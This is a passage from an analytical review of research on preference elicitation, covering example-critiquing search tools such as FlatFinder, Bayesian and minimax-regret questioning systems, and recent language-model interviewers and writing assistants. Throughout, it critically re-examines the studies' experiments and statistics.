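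Other researchers proposed showing options that are as different as possible from the best match. The home most unlike o1 is o5, an unfurnished apartment 32 minutes from the university for 650 francs. It differs from o1 in every respect, but cheaper homes offer each of these differences. o3 is also an unfurnished apartment, and o2 is just as far from the university.

The article on stimulating preferences gives a similar example with flights. A traveller has asked only for a low fare. The two cheapest flights cost 200 and 250 and leave from a big airport several hours from his home. He would rather leave from the small airport nearby, but hasn't said so. A tool that looks for variety might show him a flight from the small airport that costs 900 and lands at 18:00. He would probably dismiss it, and might conclude that the local airport is too expensive. The probabilistic strategy picks two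 flights from the local airport at 400.

A system could combine the two aims by choosing options that are partly similar to the best match and partly different from it. Viappiani and colleagues object that a general mixture varies the wrong attributes. Suggestions should vary on the attributes the user hasn't mentioned and stay close to her wishes on the ones she has. The score favors such suggestions automatically, because an option much worse on price will usually rank below many others, and to score well it has to differ from all of them on some other attribute.

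### Choosing several suggestions together

A tool with room for three suggestions should choose the group with the highest probability that at least one member becomes Pareto-optimal. The three options with the highest individual scores may not form that group, since they may all appeal to the same hidden preference. There are 1,313,400 possible groups of three among 200 homes, so Viappiani and colleagues use a greedy method. The tool takes the option with the best score, then keeps adding whichever option most raises the group's probability until it has three. This takes about 600 calculations.

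In the student's case, the tool starts with o4. With type set at one third, the formula gives o4 alone a probability of 0.44. Adding o3 would raise this to 0.60, while adding o2 would raise it only to 0.50, so the tool adds o3.

These figures are too high because the formula treats the two homes' chances as independent. Homes o3 and o4 are both unfurnished, so a wish for an unfurnished place makes both Pareto-optimal or neither, and the second home adds nothing on that attribute. If we count each possible preference only once, the probabilities are 0.55 with o3 and 0.52 with o2. o3 is still the better choice, but by much less. In a larger catalogue, the formula could fill the screen with homes that are too alike.

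The slowest step is finding which options dominate others, because the tool may have to compare every pair. That is easy with 200 homes, but 10,000 products make about 50 million pairs. The researchers expected large catalogues to need approximations.

### Learning from what the user ignores

If the student sees a flat near a metro station and says nothing about transport, she may not care about the metro. Viappiani and Faltings use such silences to choose the next suggestions in *Adaptive Suggestions for Example based Tools*. Their tool starts with prior probabilities for the possible preferences, which it can estimate from earlier users, and updates them by Bayes' rule after each round.

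Suppose the prior probability that the student wants to live near the metro is 0.3. In their simulations, the researchers assume that a user who has a preference states it with probability 0.66 when she sees an option that satisfies it, and that nobody states a preference they don't have. When the student is shown a home near the metro, the probability that she wants to live near it but says nothing is 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102, and the probability that she doesn't want to is 0.7. If she says nothing, the probability that she wants to live near the metro falls to 0.102/0.802, or about 0.13. In the next round the tool is more likely to show her homes with other kinds of transport.

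The researchers acknowledge a difficulty with the figure of 0.66. Under the look-ahead principle, a user states a new preference only if it would make an option on the screen the best one for her. Interpreting her silence correctly requires knowing whether this condition was met, which in turn requires knowing her preferences already. Using one constant probability avoids this circularity, but it treats a student who rejected the flat because of its rent like one who doesn't care about the metro. The benefit was small even for simulated users who followed the principle. With a prior based on real users, the share of preferences discovered rose from 60% to 65%.

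### Systems that choose questions instead

In another line of research, the system asks direct questions and chooses each one by how much the answer is likely to improve the final recommendation. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied this to prenatal testing. Two tests could detect Down's syndrome early in pregnancy, but both raised the risk of miscarriage, so the right choice depended on how a woman felt about each outcome. Yet doctors often recommended testing to every woman over 35.

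The system starts from a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from earlier patients. It then goes through these steps:

1. Find the course of action with the highest expected utility, given the current distribution.
2. Estimate how much utility the woman would lose, on average, if the system stopped now and recommended it.
3. Stop if this loss is below a set threshold.
4. Otherwise ask the question with the highest value of information, update the distribution with her answer, and return to step 1.

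The value of information is how much it is expected to improve the recommendation. Suppose an agent thinks a client is equally likely to care mainly about light or mainly about quiet. If she cares mainly about light, a bright flat is worth 10 to her and a quiet flat 4. If she cares mainly about quiet, the bright flat is worth 4 and the quiet flat 8. Without asking, he should recommend the bright flat, which is worth 7 on average. If he asks first, he can recommend the better flat in either case, for an average of 9, so the question is worth 2. A question is worth nothing if he would recommend the same flat whatever she answered.

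Chajewska and her co-authors tested the system on utility functions that an earlier study had recorded from 51 pregnant women. Although there were 108 possible outcomes, the system needed only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, or 5.9 to 9.0 with a stricter threshold. Because the recorded functions stood in for the women, the test measured how quickly the system could recover those functions but couldn't show whether they were accurate. The researchers note that different elicitation techniques give very different results for the same person.

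Choosing one question at a time can also make a system stop too early. Perhaps the agent would recommend a different flat only if the client both cared about quiet and was willing to pay more. Neither answer alone would change his recommendation, so each question seems worthless, although asking both could be very useful. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) deals with this by planning whole sequences of questions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of decisions over time in which the decision maker can't observe the true state directly. Here that state is the user's utility function.

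Estimating a prior takes data that designers may not have. Some methods don't need a prior, such as those in Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*. These methods keep a set of utility functions that are still possible and use it to assess regret, the difference in utility between the best option and the one recommended. The minimax-regret recommendation is the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

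*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives an example with five items and two features. The user's utility is a weighted average of the features, but the system doesn't know the weights.

| Item | First feature | Second feature | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
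| C | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If the system can recommend only one item, it should pick E, which is nobody's best item but is never terrible. If it can show two and let the user choose, it should show A and D, which reduces the largest possible regret to 0.07, compared with at least 0.45 for any pair that includes E. A tool that ranked the items one by one and showed the top two would include E, so it would also do badly here.

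Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the best set of a given size to recommend is also the best set to show when asking the user which item she likes most. A system therefore doesn't have to choose between showing good options and showing informative ones. Asking about a set works at least as well as recommending it, because the system can always recommend the item the user picks. Conversely, replacing each item in a question with whatever the system would recommend if the user picked that item produces a recommendation set that works at least as well as the question. So no question can be better than the best recommendation set, because this replacement would then produce a recommendation set better than the best one.

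All this work assumes that the user's utility function stays the same while the system learns about it. Boutilier writes that "the underlying utility function u never changes" and that questions only provide information about it. Chajewska and colleagues mention changes in preference over time as a possible but "philosophically controversial" extension. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that people often construct their preferences while deciding, and call the assumption of a fixed utility function a "methodological convenience".

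This convenience can lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose such a system were used to question one of the Las Vegas gamblers who chose the likely bet but put a higher price on the long shot. With only choice questions, it would assign a higher and higher probability to his preferring the likely bet, while with only price questions it would do the same for the long shot. Allowing for random errors in his answers wouldn't fix this, because the gamblers' reversals weren't random.

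The objection that people may not know their own trade-offs applies to abstract questions, such as the hypothetical gambles in the prenatal system, but hardly to questions that ask people to choose from a set of real products. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu also doubt that one prior can suit very different users, although their own score needs a prior too. A wrong prior may waste a place on the screen, but it does less harm in their method because a preference enters the model only when the user states it. In a Bayesian system, the prior affects the recommendation itself until the answers outweigh it. The three researchers expect direct questioning to give better results for important decisions by people who understand their own preferences.

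### What the look-ahead method takes for granted

The score depends on probabilities that somebody has to choose, and the default values can be odd. In the housing example, o2 scores 0.125 only because the defaults assume that students are as likely to want a long journey as a short one. If nobody wants a long journey, o2 drops to zero, and the δ values for distance double for o3 and o4. With one third for type, o4 then scores 0.50 and o3 about 0.41. o4 is still the best suggestion, but only because it is so far ahead of o3 on distance.

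The method also assumes that preferences on different attributes are independent. But a student might mind a long distance only if there is no bus, or want furniture in a studio but not in an apartment. Designers can add an attribute for such a combination, as they do with total travel time for flights, if they know about it in advance.

Finally, the tool can predict only preferences about attributes in its catalogue. The woman in front of the brick wall cared about light. If the catalogue lists rent, size and distance but not light, the tool can't calculate how likely a bright flat is to become her favourite, so it will show her one only by chance.

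## Whether chosen examples improve decisions

The look-ahead principle depends on a guess about when people bother to state a preference. If the guess is wrong, a tool could follow the principle perfectly and still help no one. Viappiani and colleagues tested their suggestions first on simulated users, then on visitors to a housing website, and then on 40 students who searched for a flat under supervision.

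### Simulated users

In the simulations, a program acted as the user. It had nine preferences, one for each attribute of a randomly generated catalogue, and stated one of them at the start. It then looked at five suggestions. If stating another preference would make one of the suggestions the best option, it stated that preference and got five new suggestions. It stopped when it had stated all its preferences or when stating another would not make any of the suggestions the best option.

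The researchers ran 100 simulations for each way of choosing suggestions. The table gives the average share of preferences that the tool discovered. The diverse suggestions were the five most varied of the 20 best matches. The last two columns show the researchers' own methods.

| Options in the catalogue | Random | Extreme | Diverse | Counting rule | Probabilistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
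| 50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 75 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Random suggestions do worse in a large catalogue, where more options beat a randomly chosen one. Catalogue size has little effect on how well the counting rule or the probabilistic score performs.

The lead over diverse suggestions depends heavily on the catalogue. When every attribute was a number, diverse suggestions uncovered only 5% of the preferences, while the probabilistic score uncovered 72%. In a catalogue of 160 real student homes, diverse suggestions did about as well as the counting rule, and only the probabilistic score was clearly better. The researchers think this is because the attributes of real homes are correlated, whereas in a random catalogue the most varied options are too scattered to be useful. Real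 shops' catalogues are more like the one of student homes, so the table probably exaggerates the advantage.

The simulated users also followed the look-ahead principle by design, which favours methods based on it. The researchers accept this, and used the simulations mainly to pick a method to try on people. The simulations show only how well each method recovers hidden preferences from someone who behaves as the theory assumes. They could not test whether examples help people construct preferences, because every simulated user had fixed preferences from the start.

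### Visitors to a housing website

In the winter of 2004–2005, the researchers put a search tool called FlatFinder on their laboratory's website, where students could browse real accommodation offers. The site alternated between two versions from one visitor to the next. One showed the six best matches, and the other showed the three best matches and three suggestions with high probabilistic scores.

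The researchers analysed the logs of 63 people who had revised their preferences several times. Those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their initial ones, and those who didn't added 0.64. The two groups had started with similar numbers of preferences (2.23 and 2.39) and each went through about three rounds of critiques. Chance would rarely produce such a difference (p = 0.002), so the suggestions probably led people to state more preferences.

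These people did not necessarily choose better homes. A visitor might ask for a private bathroom only because a flat on the screen has one, and then turn down a cheaper flat that would have suited her.

Both versions of FlatFinder showed six homes, so the test compared three suggestions with three more of the best matches. Pu, Viappiani and Faltings conclude in *Increasing User Decision Accuracy using Suggestions* that their suggestions are significantly better than random ones, but neither version showed random ones. Any reasonably varied set of homes might have had the same effect. Only the simulations compared the probabilistic score with simpler ways of adding variety.

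### Forty students and a hundred flats

To find out whether suggestions improve decisions, the researchers needed to know which flat was best for each person. They recruited 40 students who wanted a better place to live and divided them into two groups. One group searched first with the version that showed only the best matches and then with the version that included suggestions. The other group used them in the opposite order. After the first search, students named their favourite flat, and after the second they named a new one only if they thought it was better.

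Each student then looked through all 100 flats and said whether the first choice, the second choice or another flat seemed best. That flat was the student's target. A tool's decision accuracy is the share of students who chose their target with that tool. Marketing researchers use the same procedure and call it a switching task, because it measures how many people switch to something else after seeing all the options.

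| Group and tool | Chose their target | Preferences stated | Average rent (Swiss francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, first search, best matches only | 45% | 5.30 | 587 |
| Group 1, second search, with suggestions | 80% | 6.15 | 613 |
| Group 2, first search, with suggestions | 72% | 5.44 | 527 |
| Group 2, second search, best matches only | 67% | 4.50 | 477 |

The researchers say suggestions improve people's chance of finding their favourite option "by up to 78%". This is the relative increase in the first group, where the chance rose by 35 percentage points, from 45% to 80% (80/45 is about 1.78).

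It is also the most favourable comparison in the table, because these students had already searched once when they first saw suggestions. The researchers argue that practice can't explain the improvement, since the second group also searched twice and its accuracy fell slightly. But that group lost the suggestions when it gained the practice, so the two effects may have cancelled out. If suggestions add s points to accuracy and practice adds p, the first group's results give s + p = 35 and the second group's give p − s = −5. Then s = 20 and p = 15, so practice would account for almost half of the 35 points.

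This calculation assumes that suggestions stop helping once students no longer see them. If students in the second group remembered what they had learned from the suggestions, as the researchers believe, 20 points is an underestimate.

A simpler approach is to ignore the second search and compare the groups on the first tool they used. That comparison involves no practice, and gives 45% without suggestions and 72% with them. The researchers don't report a test of this difference, but the percentages allow one. They fit 9 students out of 20 and 13 out of 18, which suggests that two students are missing from the second group's figures. The difference is then 27 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +52, and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.11. (Some of the article's other averages fit 14 out of 20 in the second group, which would make the difference 25 points and p about 0.20.)

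So suggestions may have helped a great deal or not at all. A 27-point difference would be very useful to people looking for a home, but the experiment was too small to establish it. With about 50 students in each group, the researchers would have had a four in five chance of detecting a difference of that size.

The evidence that the first group improved between its two searches is stronger, though perhaps weaker than reported. Pu and colleagues report a rise from 45% to 80%, with t = −2.6 and p = 0.00076. For 20 students, that t value corresponds to a one-sided p of about 0.009, so the published figure may have one zero too many. Either way, the students did better the second time, but the test can't separate the effect of the suggestions from the effect of practice.

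Ties are another weakness of the measure. Ten students in the second group changed their choice when they lost the suggestions, and six of them said the new flat was only as good as the old one. A student who likes two flats equally has no single target, so the tool's accuracy depends on which one she happens to name.

### Did stating more preferences help?

Suggestions are supposed to help by getting people to state more preferences, and averaged over both searches, students stated 5.8 with suggestions and 4.8 without. But in the first search the two groups stated almost the same number, 5.44 and 5.30, although their accuracy differed by 27 points. So if suggestions caused that difference, they didn't do it by increasing the number of preferences.

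The researchers tested this explanation with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case the number of preferences stated. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). In a group of 40, this doesn't refute the explanation, but it provides little support for it. The researchers suggest that students who saw suggestions may have stated better preferences as well as more of them.

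Some students may also have seen a suggestion they liked and taken it. A student who had asked only for a low rent might see an unfurnished studio near the university and choose it without telling the tool that she cared about furniture or distance. The suggestion would have helped her find a home, but her preference model would be as incomplete as before. This matters little if the tool is only for finding a flat, but a lot if somebody wants to use her recorded preferences for other decisions.

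The researchers also looked at the students who missed their target in the first search. Of those who stated more preferences in the second search, 83% found it, compared with 45% of those who didn't. They report this difference as significant (p = 0.04). But the percentages fit 5 of 6 students and 5 of 11, and an exact test on such small groups gives a one-sided p of about 0.16.

The comparison is also confounded, because the suggestions could have helped students directly. The average number of preferences rose in the group that gained suggestions and fell in the group that lost them, so students who stated more preferences the second time were also more likely to be looking at suggestions.

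### What the higher rent means

Students chose flats that cost 570 francs on average with suggestions and 532 without, a difference of about 7%. The researchers treat this as a sign of satisfaction, since people should pay more only for a flat they like better in other ways.

The first searches gave the opposite result. Students who began with suggestions chose flats at 527 francs, and those who began without them chose flats at 587. The 7% comes from the second searches, in which the first group moved to slightly more expensive flats and the second group to cheaper ones. The researchers suggest that students in the first group had resigned themselves to a high rent after a poor first search and were willing to pay a little more for features they discovered through the suggestions.

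That may be right, but a higher rent is ambiguous evidence, because a good letting agent and a pushy one can both get a client to spend more. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the client still thought the extra money was well spent after living in the flat for a while.

### Other tests of critiquing tools

*Evaluating Preference-based Search Tools* makes a stronger claim for critiquing in general. It compares two versions of an example-critiquing tool with the kind of form most shopping sites used. People who criticised examples chose accurately almost three times as often as people who filled in the form, with only slightly more effort. This result supports the argument that a form can lead people to ask for the wrong things, but it doesn't show which examples a tool should display.

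Pu and Chen describe an experiment in which 28 people chose a product and then used a tool that showed them alternatives that were better in some respects and worse in others. Accuracy rose by up to 57%. Like the students in FlatFinder's first group, these people used the tool only after making a choice without it, so some of the rise could again be due to practice.

In a later comparison, 36 people chose more accurately, with less effort and more confidence, when they could make up their own critiques than when they had to pick from critiques that the system proposed. Chen and Pu, in *Hybrid Critiquing-based Recommender Systems*, found that letting users write their own critiques in a system that also proposed them raised accuracy and reduced effort as well. A proposed critique such as "cheaper, with a slower processor" is of little use to someone whose complaint is about the weight.

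People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they have done. In *Evaluating product search and recommender systems for E-commerce environments*, Pu, Chen and Kumar (2008) had 22 people search for flats with an example-critiquing tool and with an ordinary sortable list. The tasks had right and wrong answers. One was to find a flat five square metres bigger than their favourite while giving up something on at most two other attributes. People made fewer mistakes with the critiquing tool, and they were also faster with it on the harder tasks. But more people felt confident with the list than with the tool, and ten of the 22 preferred the list.

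Some users complained that the critiquing tool was hiding something, because it showed only seven flats when the list showed all 50. In a follow-up trial, the researchers let people scroll through all 50 in the critiquing tool, but only one person chose a flat outside the first seven. People apparently wanted to know they could see everything, even if they weren't going to look. Users' confidence improved when a later version displayed all 50 flats at once, with the seven recommended ones in larger type.

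All these tests of accuracy come from researchers at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, where Viappiani and colleagues developed the look-ahead method. Other groups have tested critiquing tools on people, but Pu, Chen and Kumar point out that the tests of dynamic critiquing had mainly measured how long the search took. In a 2005 trial by McCarthy and others, which Pu and Chen describe, people who often used ready-made combinations of critiques cut their searches from 29 rounds to 6. Participants chose how often to use the combinations, so the frequent users may have been in more of a hurry or easier to please. A search can also be short because someone settled for the first tolerable option, as the shopper with the heavy laptop did.

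In 2010, Chen and Pu avoided self-selection by randomly assigning 44 people to one of two systems for finding a tablet computer or a digital camera. Both systems proposed critiques and let people write their own. One based its proposals only on patterns in the catalogue, and the other also used the preferences the user had already stated. People using the second system spent 4.1 minutes on average, compared with 6.0 for the first, and visited 6.2 pages, compared with 10.6.

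The better proposals may not account for all of the improvement, because the faster system also showed sample products beside each proposed critique, while the other required an extra click to see them. Users saw more than twice as many products with the faster system (53.5 against 22.3), despite the shorter search. However, they were no more confident in their choices, and Chen and Pu didn't ask them to review the whole catalogue afterwards, so it isn't clear whether they chose any better.

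### A target found or a target formed

The FlatFinder experiment can't show that each student had a favourite flat in the database before using the tool, although the word "target" suggests it. Each student reviewed the 100 flats only once, after using both versions of the tool. If a suggestion had given a student the idea of living near the metro, she would probably still want that during the review. The tool would then be counted as finding her target, even though its suggestion had led her to want that flat.

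More than half of the first group ended up rejecting their first choice, even though they had searched for it for eight minutes on average. This counts against the idea that students simply grew attached to whatever they had picked. Of the 40 students, 27 had looked for a flat in the area before. They presumably knew that they wanted a low rent and a short journey, and mainly needed help finding out what was available.

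Less reassuringly, the second group stated fewer preferences when the suggestions disappeared, 4.50 on average instead of 5.44. If the suggestions had brought out lasting preferences, the students would probably have entered them again, since they were still looking for a home for themselves and only minutes had passed. Some of the preferences may have been reactions to the flats on the screen and faded when those flats were gone. But the second search took less than half as long as the first, so the students may just have been tired of entering preferences.

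A different experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Half the students would see suggested flats that vary in distance from the metro, and the other half would see suggested flats that vary in size. All the students would then review the full list. If the suggestions only remind people of what they already want, both halves should choose similar flats, because the full list would remind everyone of both distance and size. If the first half still chose flats closer to a station than the second half did, the suggestions would have changed what they wanted.

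Repeating the review a week later would show whether such a change lasts. Simon's job seekers had mostly returned to their original ratings after a week. A tenant may have signed a lease by then, which would make her choice harder to undo.

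## Language models that help people find out what they want

A search tool can only show what is in its catalogue, and it compares those options on attributes its designers listed beforehand. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to write text, can produce a new essay or poem, and the reader can object to anything in it, including features nobody had thought to list.

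### Examples written to order

*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who asks a language model for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is neutral and formal. She feels it is wrong but can't say why, so she asks for "a unique tone". The model asks what kind of unique tone she means, and she doesn't know. It then writes one draft that is too emotional for her and another that is too distant. She realises only after several more turns that she wants a narrator who reveals personal things but stays emotionally restrained.

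The emotional draft revealed a lot and expressed a lot of feeling, while the cooler one did less of both. Because she disliked both drafts, she could work out that she wanted more of one quality and less of the other. A form with a menu of tones would probably have treated disclosure and feeling as a single attribute.

A system that invents examples without a list of attributes can't calculate which one would become the best if the user stated one more preference, as the look-ahead principle requires, so it has to guess what to vary. It may also show products that don't exist. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) tested shopping assistants based on language models, and the one that used Claude Haiku 4.5 showed made-up products in 47% of its conversations. Invented examples are less of a problem for essays, because a draft that the user likes is already what she asked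 for.

### Models as interviewers

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reported an early test of language models in this role, called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. OpenAI's GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes and then predicted their decisions about new cases. Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept as valid.

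GPT-4 wrote examples for one group to judge, such as an invented article about yoga and mental health. It asked another group yes-or-no questions, and another open questions, such as which hobbies they enjoyed and why. A comparison group wrote a paragraph about what they wanted, with no questions from GPT-4. The researchers scored each prediction by the probability GPT-4 had given to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, the prediction scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no.

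No method was best on all three subjects. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs on all three, although the study was too small to establish this for the moral subject. Open questions did especially well for articles, significantly beating two methods in which people labeled existing news stories. For email addresses, only the generated examples led to significantly better predictions than asking nothing.

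This pattern is plausible. A question about hobbies can cover hundreds of articles, whereas a person's reaction to one invented article may not help predict their reaction to the next. Most people, however, have no ready-made rule about plus signs in email addresses, but they can still say whether a particular address looks acceptable. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. Li and colleagues found no sign that talking to GPT-4 had shifted people's later judgements, though with 20 to 30 people for each method and subject they could have missed a small shift.

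Later work has mostly tried to choose better questions. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, combined a language model with Bayesian methods for finding informative questions. Chajewska and her co-authors had earlier used similar methods for prenatal tests, without a language model. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compares its method with a language model given only instructions for interviewing people. The instructions are to offer set levels, such as "brief", "moderate" or "detailed", and to omit anything the user has no strong preference about from their profile. That should keep some non-attitudes out of the profile, as long as users admit to having no preference.

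### Criteria that change during grading

GATE assumes that people can judge an example once they see it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people's standards can change while they judge. They built a tool called EvalGen for software developers who need to check thousands of language model outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria, asks the developer to grade some outputs as good or bad, and uses those grades to choose automatic tests for the rest.

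Nine practitioners tried EvalGen on a model whose task was to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. They changed their criteria as they graded, a process the researchers call criteria drift. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to do some grading to find out what their criteria were. One participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag such as #Nike and sometimes wrote just "Nike", and had to decide whether either was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

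Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two participants had required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing the model's outputs, they wanted to require this only of most entities.

An added criterion may be a latent preference that the output brought to mind, like the traveller's dislike of Heathrow. The relaxed rule about proper nouns is harder to interpret. The two participants may have realised that their original rule was stricter than they needed, or they may have lowered their standards to match what the model could do, like the woman who stopped asking for a bright flat once she learned the price.

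One participant twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, despite not thinking it was bad, so consistent grades can hide a change of mind. The study can't measure how common criteria drift is, because it was small and recruited people interested in this problem. It does show that even experts may write an incomplete list of criteria if they write it before looking at the outputs.

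For this reason, two recent tools start from the outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which helps people derive scoring rules by comparing outputs that got the same score with outputs that got different ones. *RubricCraft* (2026) names EvalGen as its closest precedent and looks for criteria where solutions to a task diverge.

### A simulated user who doesn't know yet

Kim and colleagues wanted to train a language model to show people useful alternatives at the right time. This requires thousands of conversations in which someone knows what the user has discovered so far, but nobody can observe that in a real person. So they used a language model to simulate a user with a hidden list of wishes, which they call intents and arrange in trees from vague to specific. For example, "includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet", which leads to "includes a cat".

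The researchers made the trees from existing stories, news articles and drawings. A language model listed the specific requirements that each work met, rewrote them in increasingly general terms, and arranged the results into trees. Each work had about 27 intents on average, in five or six trees. Crowdworkers checked 314 pairs of neighbouring intents and judged that 86% were about the same aspect of the work. In 85% of those, they judged the lower intent to be meaningfully more specific.

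At each point in a conversation, each of the simulated user's intents is undiscovered, emerging or discovered. The user can state a discovered intent outright ("I want a cat, not a dog") but can only hint at an emerging one ("maybe a smaller animal?"). If all the remaining intents are undiscovered, the user can say only that something feels wrong.

The model can unlock an intent only after unlocking the one above it. Once it has unlocked "pet", it can unlock "cat" by writing a story with a cat in it or by asking the user whether she would like a cat. Asking "What type of pet?" doesn't work, because the question doesn't mention cats and the user can't yet name them herself. "What tone do you want?" fails too, because it doesn't mention a specific tone. Under this rule, both examples and questions can work if they present the user with a specific possibility.

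Near misses also help. Each intent has a threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and every related alternative in a response counts for 0.25. Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.6, and the model offers one story about a dog and another about a rabbit. Together they count for 0.5, which isn't enough, but the threshold falls by that amount to 0.1. If the next story is about a hamster, its 0.25 exceeds the remaining 0.1, and "cat" moves from undiscovered to emerging. The threshold then returns to 0.6 for the step from emerging to discovered. In this way, contrasting drafts can help the essay writer even when she likes none of them.

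### Rewarding discovery

The model earns a reward for each response, equal to the number of intents the response unlocks minus a penalty for length:

R = new intents − min(0.001 × max(0, tokens − 250), 1)

A response of 750 tokens (words or parts of words) that unlocks two intents scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, where 0.5 is the penalty for length. The penalty never exceeds 1, so even a very long response doesn't lose points overall if it unlocks at least one intent.

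The researchers trained two small models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. To produce training material, they had two larger models answer the simulated user at every turn, kept the answer with the higher reward, and continued the conversation from there. Training then had up to three stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the small model learns to imitate the conversations made up of the better answers.
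2. In direct preference optimisation, it sees the better and worse answers from each turn and learns to make the better one more likely.
3. In group relative policy optimisation, which the researchers used only for Qwen, the model writes four answers of its own, the simulated user scores them, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Imitation alone taught Qwen to offer options too often. In creative writing, 43% of its three-turn sequences contained only questions or sets of options, whereas 91% of the untrained model's sequences contained only single drafts. Later training stages produced a better balance. A model needs both kinds of response because more specific intents become available only after the user has settled the general ones.

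### Gains and non-gains

The researchers compared the trained models with the original models, both with and without instructions to help users discover what they want. For Llama, they also included CollabLLM, which other researchers had trained to ask follow-up and clarifying questions. The table gives the best discovery score among these baselines and the best among the versions trained with DiscoverLLM. The score is the share of intents discovered in five turns, excluding those that every model or no model discovered.

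| Task | Llama, best baseline | Llama, DiscoverLLM | Qwen, best baseline | Qwen, DiscoverLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 38.2 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Technical writing | 49.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Drawing | 45.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 48.9 |

Qwen's score in creative writing rose by 6.2 points, or about 16%. The published figure of 13.7% is the gain divided by the new score instead of the old one. Llama gained nothing in technical writing. Kim and colleagues think this is because news articles share conventions that a draft has to get right first, and the trained model varied those conventions too.

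Discovering more intents didn't always produce a better text. In creative writing, the Llama version that discovered the most intents satisfied 28.4% of the most specific intents in its final story, compared with 30.0% for the untrained model. Qwen's final version improved from 30.8% to 33.7%.

Instructing the models without training them had mixed effects. It raised Qwen's discovery score in creative writing from 35.2 to 39.0 but lowered Llama's score in drawing from 45.6 to 40.0. The instructed Llama mainly asked clarifying questions that the simulated user couldn't answer, while Qwen offered concrete options.

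That difference can't show that concrete options work better on people, because the researchers built the simulated user to be unable to answer such questions. Viappiani's simulated users had the same limitation. The trained Llama kept its lead when the researchers ran the simulated user on other language models or made near misses count three times as much. The gain therefore doesn't depend on one particular simulator, but all of these simulated users discovered their intents by the same basic rule.

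### Seventy-five writers

Kim and colleagues then asked 75 people to write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Each person exchanged at least eight messages with the model and rated the interaction from 1 to 10. Of the people who used DiscoverLLM, 84% gave a rating of 8 or higher, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original model plus instructions.

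The article doesn't give the group sizes, but these percentages fit 21, 20 and 18 people in groups of 25. If so, DiscoverLLM led the original model by one person and the instructed model by three, and chance could easily produce either gap. The instructed model explored more than the original but got fewer high ratings, so the ratings don't show that people prefer a model that explores.

In written comments, participants found the original model reliable but repetitive, and some called its writing generic. The instructed model gave people ideas, but some felt it wasted time before starting the task. Some wrote that DiscoverLLM "anticipated what I was thinking", while others found its options overwhelming or rather standardised. One complained that it had deleted an idea they had only asked it to adjust.

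The simulated user never changes her mind once she has discovered an intent, so the researchers checked whether real people do. They found genuine reversals, such as a switch from free verse to rhyme, in only 4 of the 75 conversations. They may have missed some, because they read only the conversations that a language model had flagged as likely to contain a reversal. Each conversation also took place in one short session, and a person who had just built a preference could stick to it for that long as easily as one who had always held it.

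Kim and colleagues write that they "model discovery rather than construction". Each simulated user's tree is complete before the conversation starts, so the model can bring out only what the user is already disposed to like. The user's intents are therefore similar to Simonson's inherent preferences. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may start with no direction and build their intents entirely from what the assistant shows them, which would give the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting.

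### Interviews for social media feeds

A larger experiment tested whether people prefer what they get after an interview. The social network Bluesky lets users create their own feeds, and a language model can rank posts by a written description. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like. A language model then interviewed half of them. The other half wrote a new description after receiving written guidance to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel while using it, and what to avoid.

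The interviewer asked about the feed's purpose, then its topics, then the qualities of a good post, and often included examples in its questions. For instance, a fan of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, had named only two teams in his original description. The interviewer asked whether he wanted strictly factual updates or would accept some excitement and hype. He chose factual updates and rated this preference as essential.

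Each participant then compared the feed from their first description with the feed from their second.

| How they made the second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

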